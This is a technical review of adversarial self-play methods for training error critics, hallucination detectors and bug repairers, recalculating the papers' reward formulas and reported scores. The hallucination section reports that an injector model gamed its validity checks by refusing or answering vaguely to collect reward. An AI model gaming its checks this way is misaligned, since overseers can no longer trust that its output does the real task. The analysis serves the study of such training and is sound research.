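According to the appendix, the injector cannot collapse onto a few errors because every possible text keeps some probability, but that probability can be tiny. If two errors were equally likely at the start and one now fools the critic 20 percentage points more often, the injector's best policy under the paper's weights makes that error e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. The critic would then hardly ever see the less successful error.

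### One die, three errors

The evidence that the injector's errors became subtler comes from a single problem. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll shows a 2.

At training step 500, the injector listed 1 and 3 as the die's odd faces but counted three of them. At step 1,000, it misread the rule and doubled every number after an odd roll. By step 3,000, it had worked out both versions of the die correctly, with a 2 on two of six faces after an odd first roll and on one of six after an even one. It then took the plain average of 2/6 and 1/6 and got 1/4. But an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9.

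The last error is clearly harder to spot than the first, but Juneja and colleagues chose this example, and one problem can't show how common such errors became. The three rewrites also cover different parts of the solution, so some of the apparent progress may come from the choice of step. The paper prints only one correct step for comparison, the count of odd and even faces, and almost the only mistake possible there is a miscount. A step that combines two probabilities can also contain a conceptual mistake. A frozen-opponent test on one fixed set of steps would be better evidence.

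### The claimed gain and the recalculated one

Juneja and colleagues tested the critic mainly by letting it guide four solver models, with up to five attempts at each step. They report that the solvers scored an average of 3.4 points higher than with ReST-MCTS across five sets of mathematics and science problems. The figure in the paper's main table is smaller. Below, "plain mean" is the simple average of the five scores in each row.

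| Solver | ReST-MCTS, printed average | ReST-MCTS, plain mean | Adversarial critic, printed average | Adversarial critic, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 |

The plain means differ by about 2.3 points on average. The printed averages don't give 3.4 either, as they differ by about 4.6 points on average. Most of that difference comes from the 72.6 printed for Gemma-3-27B, which doesn't fit the scores in its row (93.2, 70.3, 84.3, 90.6 and 61.2). Many of the printed averages appear to weight each test by its number of problems. Weighting this row the same way gives 82.6, so 72.6 is probably a one-digit typo. With weighted averages throughout, the overall gain is about 2.4 points.

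The slip also affects one of the paper's conclusions. Juneja and colleagues write that critics trained on fixed data can lose their value as solvers get larger, and they base this on ReST-MCTS scoring 7.6 points below the best prompting method on Gemma-3-27B. If its score is 82.6 rather than 72.6, ReST-MCTS is 2.4 points ahead and the decline disappears.

The gain also varies across tests. It averages 5.2 points on OlympiadBench and 3.1 on JEEBench, though the paper claims 5.3 for JEEBench. On MATH500, whose problems come from the same collection as the training data, the adversarial critic is 0.9 points behind. This pattern supports the summary Juneja and colleagues wrote for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, which emphasizes larger gains on unfamiliar problems.

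On SciBench, a set of university science problems, the adversarially trained critic outperforms ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points. But when Gemma-3-12B is the solver, it scores 43.2% with this critic and 47.6% with tree-of-thought prompting, in which the solver explores several lines of reasoning without a trained critic.

The advantage was larger when the critic supplied rewards for training. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 after training with the adversarial critic, 83.0% with ReST-MCTS and 80.0% with a reward for the final answer alone. Across the five tests, training with the adversarial critic beat training with ReST-MCTS by an average of 4.4 points. The reward summed the critic's probabilities over all steps, so it favored longer solutions as well as better ones. ReST-MCTS is still the closest comparison available, and the lead over it is substantial.

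All these tests measure the critic through a solver's final answers. Juneja and colleagues also compared critics directly with human labels on part of PRM800K, and theirs had the highest accuracy, recall and precision (the share of a critic's positive verdicts that are correct). This suggests that their critic learned something about natural errors. It does not show that the injector's improvement was the cause, because ReST-MCTS lacks an adaptive opponent but also differs in its whole method of producing training data.

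### The parts that made a difference

Removing either stabilizing method, the bonus for varied outputs or OGDA, lowers the average score below that of ReST-MCTS. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, the full method averages 84.7% on MATH500, JEEBench and OlympiadBench, and ReST-MCTS averages 81.3%. The full method's average falls to 80.4% without the bonus, 78.7% without OGDA, and 77.9% without either. So an adversarial game can do worse than fixed data if training is unstable. These comparisons support the two methods regardless of the theorem's merits, although each variant has only one reported result.

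Juneja and colleagues also replaced the injector, the critic, or both with Llama-2-13B. Using it for both raised the solvers' average accuracy by about 3.8 points, and using it as the injector helped more than using it as the critic. They suggest that a larger injector exposes the critic to a wider range of errors. But Llama-2-13B is older than Llama-3.1-8B and generally weaker at mathematics. Its different training may lead it to make different mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Pairing an injector with a critic from another model family might bring some of the same benefit without the extra computation.

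### A check that compares steps with a reference

The validity check first requires the rewrite to resemble the reference step. The rewrite must be between half and twice as long as the reference, fall within a set range of similarity in meaning, and differ in no more than 35% of its characters. The check then compares formulas and numerical values, and looks for illegal operations, unmet theorem conditions and inconsistent units. It doesn't use a language model as a judge, so it is fast and doesn't depend on whether a solver recovers from an error.

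Its main weakness is that a step can differ from the reference without being wrong. In the egg problem, suppose the reference step is 5 × 12 = 60 and the injector writes 5 × 12 − 17 = 43. The new step is correct and only skips ahead, but comparing the values would mark it as an error because 43 differs from 60. Juneja and colleagues don't report checking the labels by hand, so the share of such cases is unknown.

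As printed, the rule for combining the tests counts a step as wrong only if it fails all of them, including the tests for illegal operations and inconsistent units. The miscounted die would not count as an error, since it involves neither. The experiment presumably used a different rule, and the accuracy of the labels depends on which rule it used.

Even a perfect resemblance check would limit the injector to small changes. A solver that misunderstands a problem may take an entirely different route, and a rewrite that imitated that route would fail the check.

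### Errors that the injector seldom makes

After training, the critic repeatedly accepted steps in which a solver applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B used Jensen's inequality, which requires a function to be concave (its graph bends downward) over the whole range in question. The function x/(1 + x²) is concave only up to x = √3, and the variables in the problem could be larger, so the proof was invalid even though its conclusion was true.

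In the other case, the solver applied the alternating series test to the sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n, where ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. That test requires the sign to change with every term, but here the sign stays the same across blocks of terms. The solver concluded that the series converges absolutely. Juneja and colleagues correct this to conditional convergence, which is also wrong. The block from n = k² to n = (k + 1)² − 1 has 2k + 1 terms of roughly 1/k each, so every block adds or subtracts about 2 and the series diverges. Their mistake shows that such errors are hard to label even for people looking for them.

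Juneja and colleagues suspect that the injector struggled to produce errors of this kind, perhaps because the model was too small. The training problems may also matter, because MATH contains high-school competition problems whose solutions rarely need convergence tests. Small edits to those solutions therefore rarely produce a misapplied test. The validity check could also be responsible. If a rewrite keeps the right formula but justifies it with a theorem that does not apply, comparing the formulas shows no difference. Unless the check detects the unmet condition, the injector receives a reward of −1 and learns to avoid such errors. Counting the cases where the injector misused a theorem, and recording how the check labeled each one, would help separate these explanations.

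All three limit a critic's practice to the kinds of error that its injector can produce and its validity check can recognize. Reinforcement learning makes an error more frequent only after the injector has produced it and earned a reward. If the injector never tries a certain kind of error, the critic can remain unable to detect it indefinitely, and the game will not expose this weakness. A rising detection rate would not reveal it, because the rate does not count errors the injector never produces.

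Some skill may carry over to errors outside the training set. Juneja and colleagues report that the critic flagged a missing conversion from centimeters to meters in a chemistry problem, although it had trained only on mathematics. But the pressures in the printed solution are correct, so either the paper shows the corrected step or the critic raised a false alarm. If developers know that a type of error is missing from training, they could give the injector examples to imitate before the game starts, as Chen and colleagues did with their five types of error. For misapplied theorems, they would also need reference solutions that use theorems and a check that detects when a theorem's conditions aren't met.

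## Hallucination Self-Play: planting unsupported claims that a detector can still learn to catch

Reference solutions can expose errors in math and unit tests can expose errors in code, but neither can detect a sentence that a source document doesn't support. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang et al., 2026) trains a critic to find such sentences by setting it against an injector for three rounds. The injector's reward favors errors that the critic catches only some of the time and is zero for errors it always misses. The critic's average score rose in every round, but by less each time. The labels are the weak point, because people checked only a handful of the planted claims.

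An unsupported claim, or faithfulness hallucination, either contradicts the document or can't be verified from it, so it may still be true. For example, if the document gives only the year a chemist died, an answer that adds the correct place of death still contains a hallucination.

### How the two models train each other

Both models start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in most of the experiments. The injector begins with only a prompt asking for a plausible but incorrect answer that contradicts the given passages or goes beyond them. The prompt doesn't specify a fixed set of error types, whereas Chen and colleagues taught their injector five.

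The critic begins with supervised fine-tuning on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written responses in which people marked the unsupported parts. It outputs a list of unsupported phrases, or an empty list if it accepts the response. One version of the critic gives only the list, and another reasons in writing first. RAGTruth contains no written reasoning to imitate, so the base model wrote several explanations for each response, and Yang and colleagues kept those whose lists covered everything people had marked.

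One round then has four steps.

1. The injector receives a question and passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. It writes a group of eight answers.
2. A frozen copy of the critic judges each answer ten times. These verdicts and some automatic checks determine the injector's reward, and group-relative training updates the injector. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace human ratings.
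3. The updated injector, now frozen, writes new answers. Yang and colleagues keep those that earn a positive reward and mix them with supported answers, which the base model writes when told to stick to the passages.
4. The critic judges this mixture and earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A program can compare each verdict with a stored label, so this step counts as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

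Each training stage uses 10,000 samples, and each round continues training the previous round's critic. The critic's reward depends only on whether it flags anything, because a small injector can't reliably mark where its own errors are. A critic that flags a harmless phrase in a bad answer therefore earns the full reward.

### The reward for errors that are hard but learnable

Let ĉ be the share of the ten attempts in which the critic catches a planted claim. The injector's basic reward r is

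- 0 if ĉ = 0;
- 1 − ĉ otherwise.

A claim that the critic catches in one of ten attempts earns 0.9, and one that it catches in nine earns 0.1. Claims that the critic always or never catches earn 0 and do not enter its training data.

The detection rate that this rule favors follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the average of 1 − ĉ is 1 − p. All ten attempts miss with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, and in that case the rule takes away a reward of 1. The expected reward is therefore

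(1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which peaks at p ≈ 0.23.

| True detection rate p | Chance that all ten attempts miss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | almost 0 | 0.10 |

The variance p(1 − p) peaks at 0.5, but a target of 0.23 does the critic little harm, since about 88% of groups of eight would still contain both catches and misses. The bigger difference is that the reward favors hard errors over easy ones. Errors caught 10% and 90% of the time are equally informative by the variance measure, but the injector earns more than five times as much for the harder ones. That may be reasonable if the critic improves during the round and hard errors become easier.

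The 0.23 figure also depends on the number of attempts. With n attempts, the peak is at 1 − n^(−1/(n − 1)), or 33% for five attempts and under 5% for a hundred. Using more attempts to measure the detection rate more precisely would therefore push the injector toward errors that the critic almost never catches.

The critic caught the planted claims much more often than the favored rate. In a test on 500 held-out samples with a smaller injector, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, only 91 claims earned a positive reward. Their average reward was 0.288, so the critic caught them about 71% of the time. Yang and colleagues did not test the difficulty formula against any alternative, so their results can't show that it works better than, say, a reward centered on 50%.

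### Deciding that a claim is unsupported

Two automatic tests serve as the validity check, and a claim counts as an error if it meets either one.

The first test checks for contradictions. HotpotQA supplies a short reference answer to each question, and a response that lacks this answer counts as conflicting with the passages. A text search looks for the answer, and then the base model judges whether the response mentions it under another name. The second test checks for additions. A program extracts names, dates and similar items from the response, and any item that appears in neither the question nor the passages counts as unsupported.

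The injector soon learned to get around both tests by refusing to answer or answering vaguely. A vague answer doesn't contain the reference answer, so it passes as a contradiction even though it asserts nothing false. Yang and colleagues therefore detect refusals by keyword and evasive answers with the base model, and give both a reward of −1. Any other response receives r if it passes at least one test and −r if it passes neither.

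One of their prompts uses a question about the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy, and asks when he died. The chemist is William Crookes, who died in 1919. Suppose that the passages say so, and that the injector writes five answers with these invented detection counts:

| Answer | Result of the checks | Attempts that flag it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crookes, who died in 1905 | Error | 3 of 10 | +0.7 |
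| Crookes, who died in 2005 | Error | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Crookes, who was active in the mid-19th century | Evasive | not needed | −1 |
| Crookes, who died in 1919 | Not an error | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Crookes, whose death came in 1919 | Not an error | 2 of 10 | −0.8 |

If these five answers formed one group, the mean reward would be −0.22 and the standard deviation about 0.61. The 1905 answer would have an advantage of about +1.5, so the update would strongly favor it. But the plainly correct answer in the fourth row would also have a positive advantage, about +0.36. The rule multiplies −1 by a basic reward of 0, so a correct answer that the critic always accepts is not penalized and gets the same reward as a real error that the critic always catches.

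### What the two tests get wrong

Either test alone can mislabel a supported answer as an error. The first can fail on HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions. A response to "Were the two directors of the same nationality?" may correctly say that both were American without using the word "yes". The second can fail on a correct inference. If the passages give Crookes's dates of birth and death, his age at death follows from them, even if the text never states it.

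The base model's judgment is another source of error. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human labels on 900 answers, about a third of them to HotpotQA questions. Agreement between Qwen2.5-7B and the human annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.21 to 0.61 depending on the prompt and on which model had written the answers. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.81. The comparison is loose, because the annotators in that study judged factual correctness, while Yang and colleagues ask their model only whether a response mentions the reference answer, which is a narrower and probably easier question.

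The tests also reject real errors. Nothing supports the claim in "Crookes, who died in 1919, was Lamy's teacher" that Crookes taught Lamy, but the sentence meets neither test because its year is right and its names all come from the passages. The injector's reward is then −(1 − ĉ), which is most negative when the critic catches the error only once or twice in ten attempts. Training therefore discourages subtle mistakes about how people and events relate, much as the check used by Juneja and colleagues may have discouraged misapplied theorems.

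Labels on the supported side have a different problem. Yang and colleagues filter the base model's supposedly faithful answers against the reference answer and judged the remaining noise acceptable, but the filter, as they describe it, doesn't look for added claims. If the passages never mention where Crookes died, "Crookes died in London in 1919" counts as an error when the injector writes it but could pass as supported when the base model does. The critic could then be trained on the same sentence with opposite labels.

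### When the reward goes to supported claims

To test their safeguards, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time and read ten randomly chosen outputs from each version.

| Version | Truly unsupported, of 10 read | Claims kept for training, of 500 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 9 | 91 | 0.288 |
| No penalty for evasive answers | 7 | 277 | 0.333 |
| No test for errors | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |
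| Neither | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |

Without the tests, the injector apparently stopped planting errors. The difference between nine and none is too large to be chance, but the difference between nine and seven could easily be due to chance. Nine out of ten is also a rough estimate, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

The average reward of 1.000 doesn't fit the published formula, which gives at most 0.9 with ten attempts. The formula would give 1.000 without its exception for claims that the critic never catches. With that exception, 500 correct answers that the critic always accepted would have received no reward, and none would have entered the training data. So the experiment shows that some validity check is necessary when every miss is rewarded, but it probably overstates how badly the published rule would do without one.

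That exception is an advantage over the win-or-lose reward of Chen and colleagues, which rewards correct steps that slip through the check. But the protection ends once the critic raises even occasional false alarms. A supported claim that has passed the tests has an expected reward of 0.35 if the critic wrongly flags such claims 5% of the time. A real error that the critic catches 90% of the time has an expected reward of only 0.10.

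Wrong labels can then make up a growing share of the data as the critic improves, as they do under the win-or-lose reward. Suppose 500 claims pass the tests, but 25 of them are actually supported, and the critic has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each time it checks one of those 25. About 10 of the 25 will earn a positive reward and stay in the data. If the critic catches real errors 90% of the time, about 309 of the other 475 also stay, and 3% of the retained claims are mislabeled. If it catches them 99% of the time, only about 45 stay, and the mislabeled share rises to 18%.

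Noise at that level matters for a critic of this kind. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 15% wrong training labels lowered the performance of fine-tuned detectors on clean test data, while detectors that only saw a few labeled examples in their prompts held up better. Self-play can make matters worse because the bad examples also influence what the models produce next. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied this with a model that writes programs and a solver that predicts their output. Their validity check admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They then let through a set share of the programs that had failed:

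| Share of invalid programs admitted | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The solver in these runs was rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers, which makes collapse easier than it would be for a critic trained on labels. But a solver rewarded for correct output also collapsed on this task when the check was completely off. The apparent tolerance for a small share of invalid programs isn't reliable either. When Pu and colleagues trained with a strict check for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid programs, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the check stayed strict throughout.

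Some systems don't check their labels. In *DUEL* (2026), Qiu, Zeng and colleagues have one model write a true claim about an image and then a slightly altered false one, and a second model judges both. The labels are correct only if the first model followed its instructions. Accuracy on eight tests of visual reasoning still rose by an average of 1.4 points, so unchecked labels don't rule out progress, but they do make the results harder to interpret. The judging model's accuracy leveled off near 65%, which could be because the claims were difficult or because some "false" claims were in fact true.

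A larger check of the labels in *Hallucination Self-Play* would need few resources compared with the training. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes one possible design, a test of its labeling process on 100 texts containing 904 planted errors. The process correctly labeled all 729 of the planted errors it examined. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the factual passages it examined, a fault that a test on planted errors alone would have missed.

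### Three rounds on RAGTruth

RAGTruth's test set contains natural errors in three kinds of text: answers to questions, news summaries, and articles written from structured data. Recall below is the share of unsupported responses that the critic flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The first three columns are averages over the three tasks. All five critics write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

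| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1, answers | F1, summaries | F1, data to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.1 | 79.6 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 65.8 | 68.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on human labels | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
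| Self-play, round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 |

Self-play seems to start from the critic trained only by imitation. If so, the average F1 rose by 5.5 points in the first round, 0.9 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The average never fell, unlike in Chen and colleagues' failed second round, though the score on summaries dropped by 0.9 points in the third round. The last two gains are small enough that they might not appear if the training were repeated.

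Nearly all the improvement came from higher recall. Precision fell by 2.5 points in the first round and never recovered, so the critic was flagging responses more readily. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the task. The test included 160 unsupported answers, and the round 3 critic caught 14 more of them than the critic trained on human labels, while raising about 19 more false alarms. On data to text, where 579 responses were unsupported, it caught 93 more and raised about 25 more false alarms.

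Self-play trained only on question answering, yet its gain over human labels was smallest on that task, at 1.4 points of F1. Yang and colleagues see the 9.2-point gain on data-to-text as evidence that the critic's reasoning carries over to new tasks, but the scores alone can't separate this from other possible causes. A lower threshold for flagging would produce some of the same pattern, because extra flags are more often right where errors are common. The starting critic had caught only 55.1% of the errors in data-to-text. If some supported answers were mislabeled as errors in training, that would also make the critic flag more readily, and it would lower precision most on question answering, where precision fell from 72.0% to 66.7%.

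Yang and colleagues point out that their critic's final score nearly matches the 74.5 that GPT-4o, a much larger model, gets when it reasons before answering. But GPT-4o misses far fewer errors and raises more false alarms, flagging 83.1% of unsupported responses with a precision of 68.3%. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beats both scores when it is fine-tuned on RAGTruth to list unsupported phrases without reasoning, scoring 78.9 before self-play. One round of self-play raised that to 80.5, with slightly higher precision, and raised a similar Llama model from 77.3 to 78.4. These were the highest scores that self-play achieved, and they came from critics trained directly on human labels.

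The paper describes its method as working "without external supervision", but the method relies on human work in two places. It uses RAGTruth's annotations to select the reasoning that the critic first imitates, and HotpotQA's reference answers to determine which planted claims are valid. It would be fairer to say that self-play needs no new labels. As in the second round of Chen and colleagues, we can't tell from the scores how much the injector's improvement contributed, because every round also gives the critic another 10,000 samples.

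Progress on one benchmark can also hide losses on another. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter claim checker on planted errors aimed at its weakest categories. After one round of this training, the checker's F1 had risen 10.9 points on HaluEval, a test of hallucinations written by language models, but fallen 10.2 points on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. After three rounds, the changes were +14.9 and −12.4, and the score on ClearFacts, the main benchmark, was 0.1 points lower than at the start.

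## Self-play SWE-RL: choosing how often the opponent should succeed

Yang and colleagues rewarded their injector for errors that the critic caught only some of the time, but they did not compare that reward with a simpler one. Wei and colleagues made such a comparison in Self-play SWE-RL, a system in which one model both plants bugs in real software and repairs them. Their injector gets the highest reward for bugs that the repairer fixes about a quarter of the time. When they rewarded it for any valid bug instead, the repairer did almost as well. Training only on bugs stored from earlier runs gave worse results.

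### One model in both roles

The system uses a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model, which serves as both injector and repairer under different prompts, so every update changes both. The model starts with a runnable code repository but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

As the injector, the model works out how to run the tests, introduces a bug, and then deletes or weakens tests that would reveal it. The validity check requires the bug to change a minimum number of files and break a minimum number of tests. It also restores the changed files one at a time and rejects the bug unless restoring each one makes at least one failing test pass.

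As repairer, the model receives the damaged code and the missing tests. It usually makes eight attempts, each earning +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A failed attempt can break the code in a new way, and the system turns such failures into further bugs to repair.

### The target hidden in the reward

Let s be the share of attempts that repair a bug. The injector's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the validity check;
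- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The rule is adapted from *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a model invents coding tasks and solves them. A bug that the repairer fixes once in eight attempts earns 0.78, the highest possible reward. But the injector can influence only a bug's true solve rate, p, and the repairer will often fail all eight attempts at a barely solvable bug, so the rule may not favor such bugs.

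The rate that earns most on average follows from a short calculation. With G attempts, s has an average of p. The formula 1 − 1.8s already gives −0.8 at s = 1, so only s = 0 needs a correction. There the formula would give 1 and the rule gives −0.8, a difference of 1.8, and this happens with probability (1 − p)^G. The expected reward of a valid bug is therefore

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^G,

which is highest where (1 − p)^(G − 1) = 1/G.

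| Attempts per bug, G | Solve rate with the highest expected reward | Chance that all attempts at such a bug fail | Variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Wei and colleagues put the best success rate for eight attempts at around 0.2. The exact value is 0.26, but the injector's expected reward changes so little near its peak that aiming at 0.2 would lower it by only about 0.03.

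The number of attempts sets the difficulty of the curriculum, as it did under Yang and colleagues' rule. For errors that pass the validity check, the two rules give curves that differ only in scale and starting point, which is why ten attempts gave Yang and colleagues a similar target, 0.23.

The size of the penalty does not affect the best rate. With α in place of 0.8, the expected reward becomes 1 − (1 + α)[p + (1 − p)^G], so changing α stretches the curve without moving its peak. The peak stays in place because α sets both the penalty and the slope. If the penalty stayed at 0.8 but the middle line of the rule became 1 − s, the best rate for eight attempts would rise to 0.32. Changing α does affect how much lower the reward is for an invalid bug than for a valid one that the repairer always or never fixes. At α = 0.8, the difference is only 0.2.

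### Tents, bells and bands

Other systems build the target success rate directly into the reward. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a tent, 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, which rises in a straight line to a peak at 50% and then falls. Guo and colleagues use a bell curve, exp(−β(s − 0.5)²), where β controls the width. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system that edits images to make questions about them harder or easier, uses the same curve. Choi and colleagues reward their bug injector with a band, which gives a fixed reward inside a chosen range and nothing outside it. The table compares the rewards for eight attempts, with β = 4 as in *VICO* and an example band from 0.35 to 0.65.

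| Successes in 8 attempts | Self-play SWE-RL | Tent | Bell | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.58 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

The tent and the bell, like the variance p(1 − p), assign the same value to one success in eight as to seven in eight. Their target also stays at 50% regardless of the number of attempts.

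In practice, VICO's bell-shaped reward is close to a fixed band of accepted solve rates. Before updating the editor, Lu and colleagues discard edits with a solve rate outside 0.35 to 0.65. With eight attempts per edit, that leaves edits with three, four or five successes, which have rewards of 0.94, 1 and 0.94. The editor then learns by imitating the remaining edits, with five copies of each edit that has a solve rate of exactly 50% and four copies of each of the others.

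Wei and colleagues also consider a reward of the form s^a(1 − s)^b, whose target success rate is about a/(a + b). With a = b = 1, its expected value is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G, which is proportional to the variance of the repairer's reward for any number of attempts G. This version would therefore reward the injector directly for the strength of the training signal.

All these rewards depend on a solve rate estimated from a few attempts. Guo and colleagues prove that the chance of the bell-shaped reward ranking two tasks wrongly falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But for tasks with true solve rates of 50% and 20%, their upper bound on that chance drops below 5% only after about 220 attempts. With eight attempts, the 50% task ties with the 20% task or ranks below it about 27% of the time.

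### Should the target stay at 50%?

The argument for 50% assumes that changing a task's difficulty has no drawback. Lu and colleagues argue that it does, and that the best target therefore moves as the learner improves. Given a question about one bar in a chart, their editor might add other bars with nearly the same value. A program redraws the chart from the altered data and looks up the new answer, and a solver model then tries the question.

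As the solver improves, it answers more of the unedited questions, so the editor has to make larger changes to bring it back to 50%. Heavily edited images look less like natural ones, and skills learned from them may not help with ordinary charts. Let q be the solve rate before editing and p the rate after it. Lu and colleagues model the benefit of a round as

C·p(1 − p) − D(p − q)²,

where C stands for how much the solver can still learn and D for the cost of unnatural images. The benefit is greatest at

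p = 1/2 + [D/(C + D)](q − 1/2).

Early in training, C is large and the best target is close to 50%. As C shrinks, the best target moves toward q. If C and D are equal and the solver answers 90% of the unedited questions correctly, the best target is 70%. Lu and colleagues cannot measure C or D directly, so they kept the target at 50% in training. As support for the model, they offer results on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, where the solver's accuracy was 76.90% before training.

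| Round | Accuracy (%) | Change | Solve rate before editing | Solve rate after editing | Edits within 0.35 to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.24 | +8.34 | 0.846 | 0.622 | 53.4% |
| 2 | 87.50 | +2.26 | 0.829 | 0.502 | 29.5% |
| 3 | 88.47 | +0.97 | 0.822 | 0.502 | 21.2% |
| 4 | 89.12 | +0.65 | 0.848 | 0.387 | 20.5% |
| 5 | 88.94 | −0.18 | 0.889 | 0.375 | 11.1% |

The shrinking gains fit the model, but they would fit almost any account of a solver nearing its limit. The solve rates contradict the model's prediction that the best target in round 5 lies between 0.5 and 0.889. The measured rate after editing was 0.375. Lu and colleagues describe the fall from 0.502 to 0.375 as following the predicted target, although the rate moved in the opposite direction. The editor had apparently started making questions too hard, which could explain the small loss in round 5 even if 50% was the right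 target throughout.

The average solve rate also doesn't show how much the rate varied between edits. In round 3 the average was almost exactly 50%, but only 21.2% of edits fell within the band. If every edit had a true solve rate of 50%, about 71% would have fallen within it. If every number of successes from zero to eight were equally common, 33% would have. Many edits must therefore have been far too easy or far too hard. Lu and colleagues warn of this effect in an appendix on their early experiments. The method of Guo and colleagues is open to the same problem because it measures one success rate over a whole batch of task variations.

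About two thirds of the total gain came in round 1, before the bell-curve reward had changed the editor. By then the editor had only imitated GPT-5 demonstrations that Lu and colleagues had selected because the edits moved the solve rate closer to the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning without an editor reached 83.8%, so most of the first round's gain may have been possible without edited images.

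### Harder questions and worse labels in R-Zero

A 50% target creates a different problem when the labels come from the learner's own answers. In R-Zero, one model writes mathematics problems and another, the solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and s is the share of attempts that agree with it. The solver trains on the problems for which three to seven attempts match the label.

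The reward for difficulty therefore works against the accuracy of the labels. It is highest when only half the attempts agree, and an answer that half the attempts give is more likely to be wrong than one that nearly all give.

The problems became harder. Huang and colleagues ran a frozen-opponent test with the solver from the first iteration, using GPT-4o's answers as the standard, and it answered 59% of the first iteration's problems correctly but only 47% of the third's. Over the same three iterations, label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The decline was even steeper in a separate check with Gemini as the standard. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics tests for a model that started at 42.57.

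| Iteration | Average score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% |

Scores were still rising when about half the labels were wrong, then fell by 2.6 points in the fourth iteration. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels were the only cause. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached its best score after the first iteration, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model in the table kept improving until 48.8% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its biases. Another possibility is that larger models are less affected by wrong labels.

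When a single model played both roles, its score peaked at 47.31 in the first iteration and fell to 43.89 by the fourth. Its labels were also less accurate than those of the two-model version in every iteration. Self-play SWE-RL also uses one model for both roles but reports no such decline. One likely reason is that unit tests, rather than the model's own votes, determine which repairs are right.

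Across four base models, solvers scored 1.5 to 4.9 points higher with problems from a trained writer than with problems from an untrained one. But the writer's reward also included a penalty for repetition, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of aiming at 50%. Removing the penalty lowered the mathematics average by 3.3 points, while removing the difficulty filter from the solver's training data lowered it by 1.7. On tests of general reasoning, scores fell by 4.5 points without the filter and 2.4 without the penalty. The filter also removes some unreliable labels, so the loss from removing it may not come from difficulty alone.

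### The feedback that made little difference

Wei and colleagues tested their system on natural bugs. Self-play raised the share of problems solved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro (731 more complex ones). Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did. The system also stayed ahead of a model trained on the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and tests. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so the 10.4-point gain is too large to be noise.

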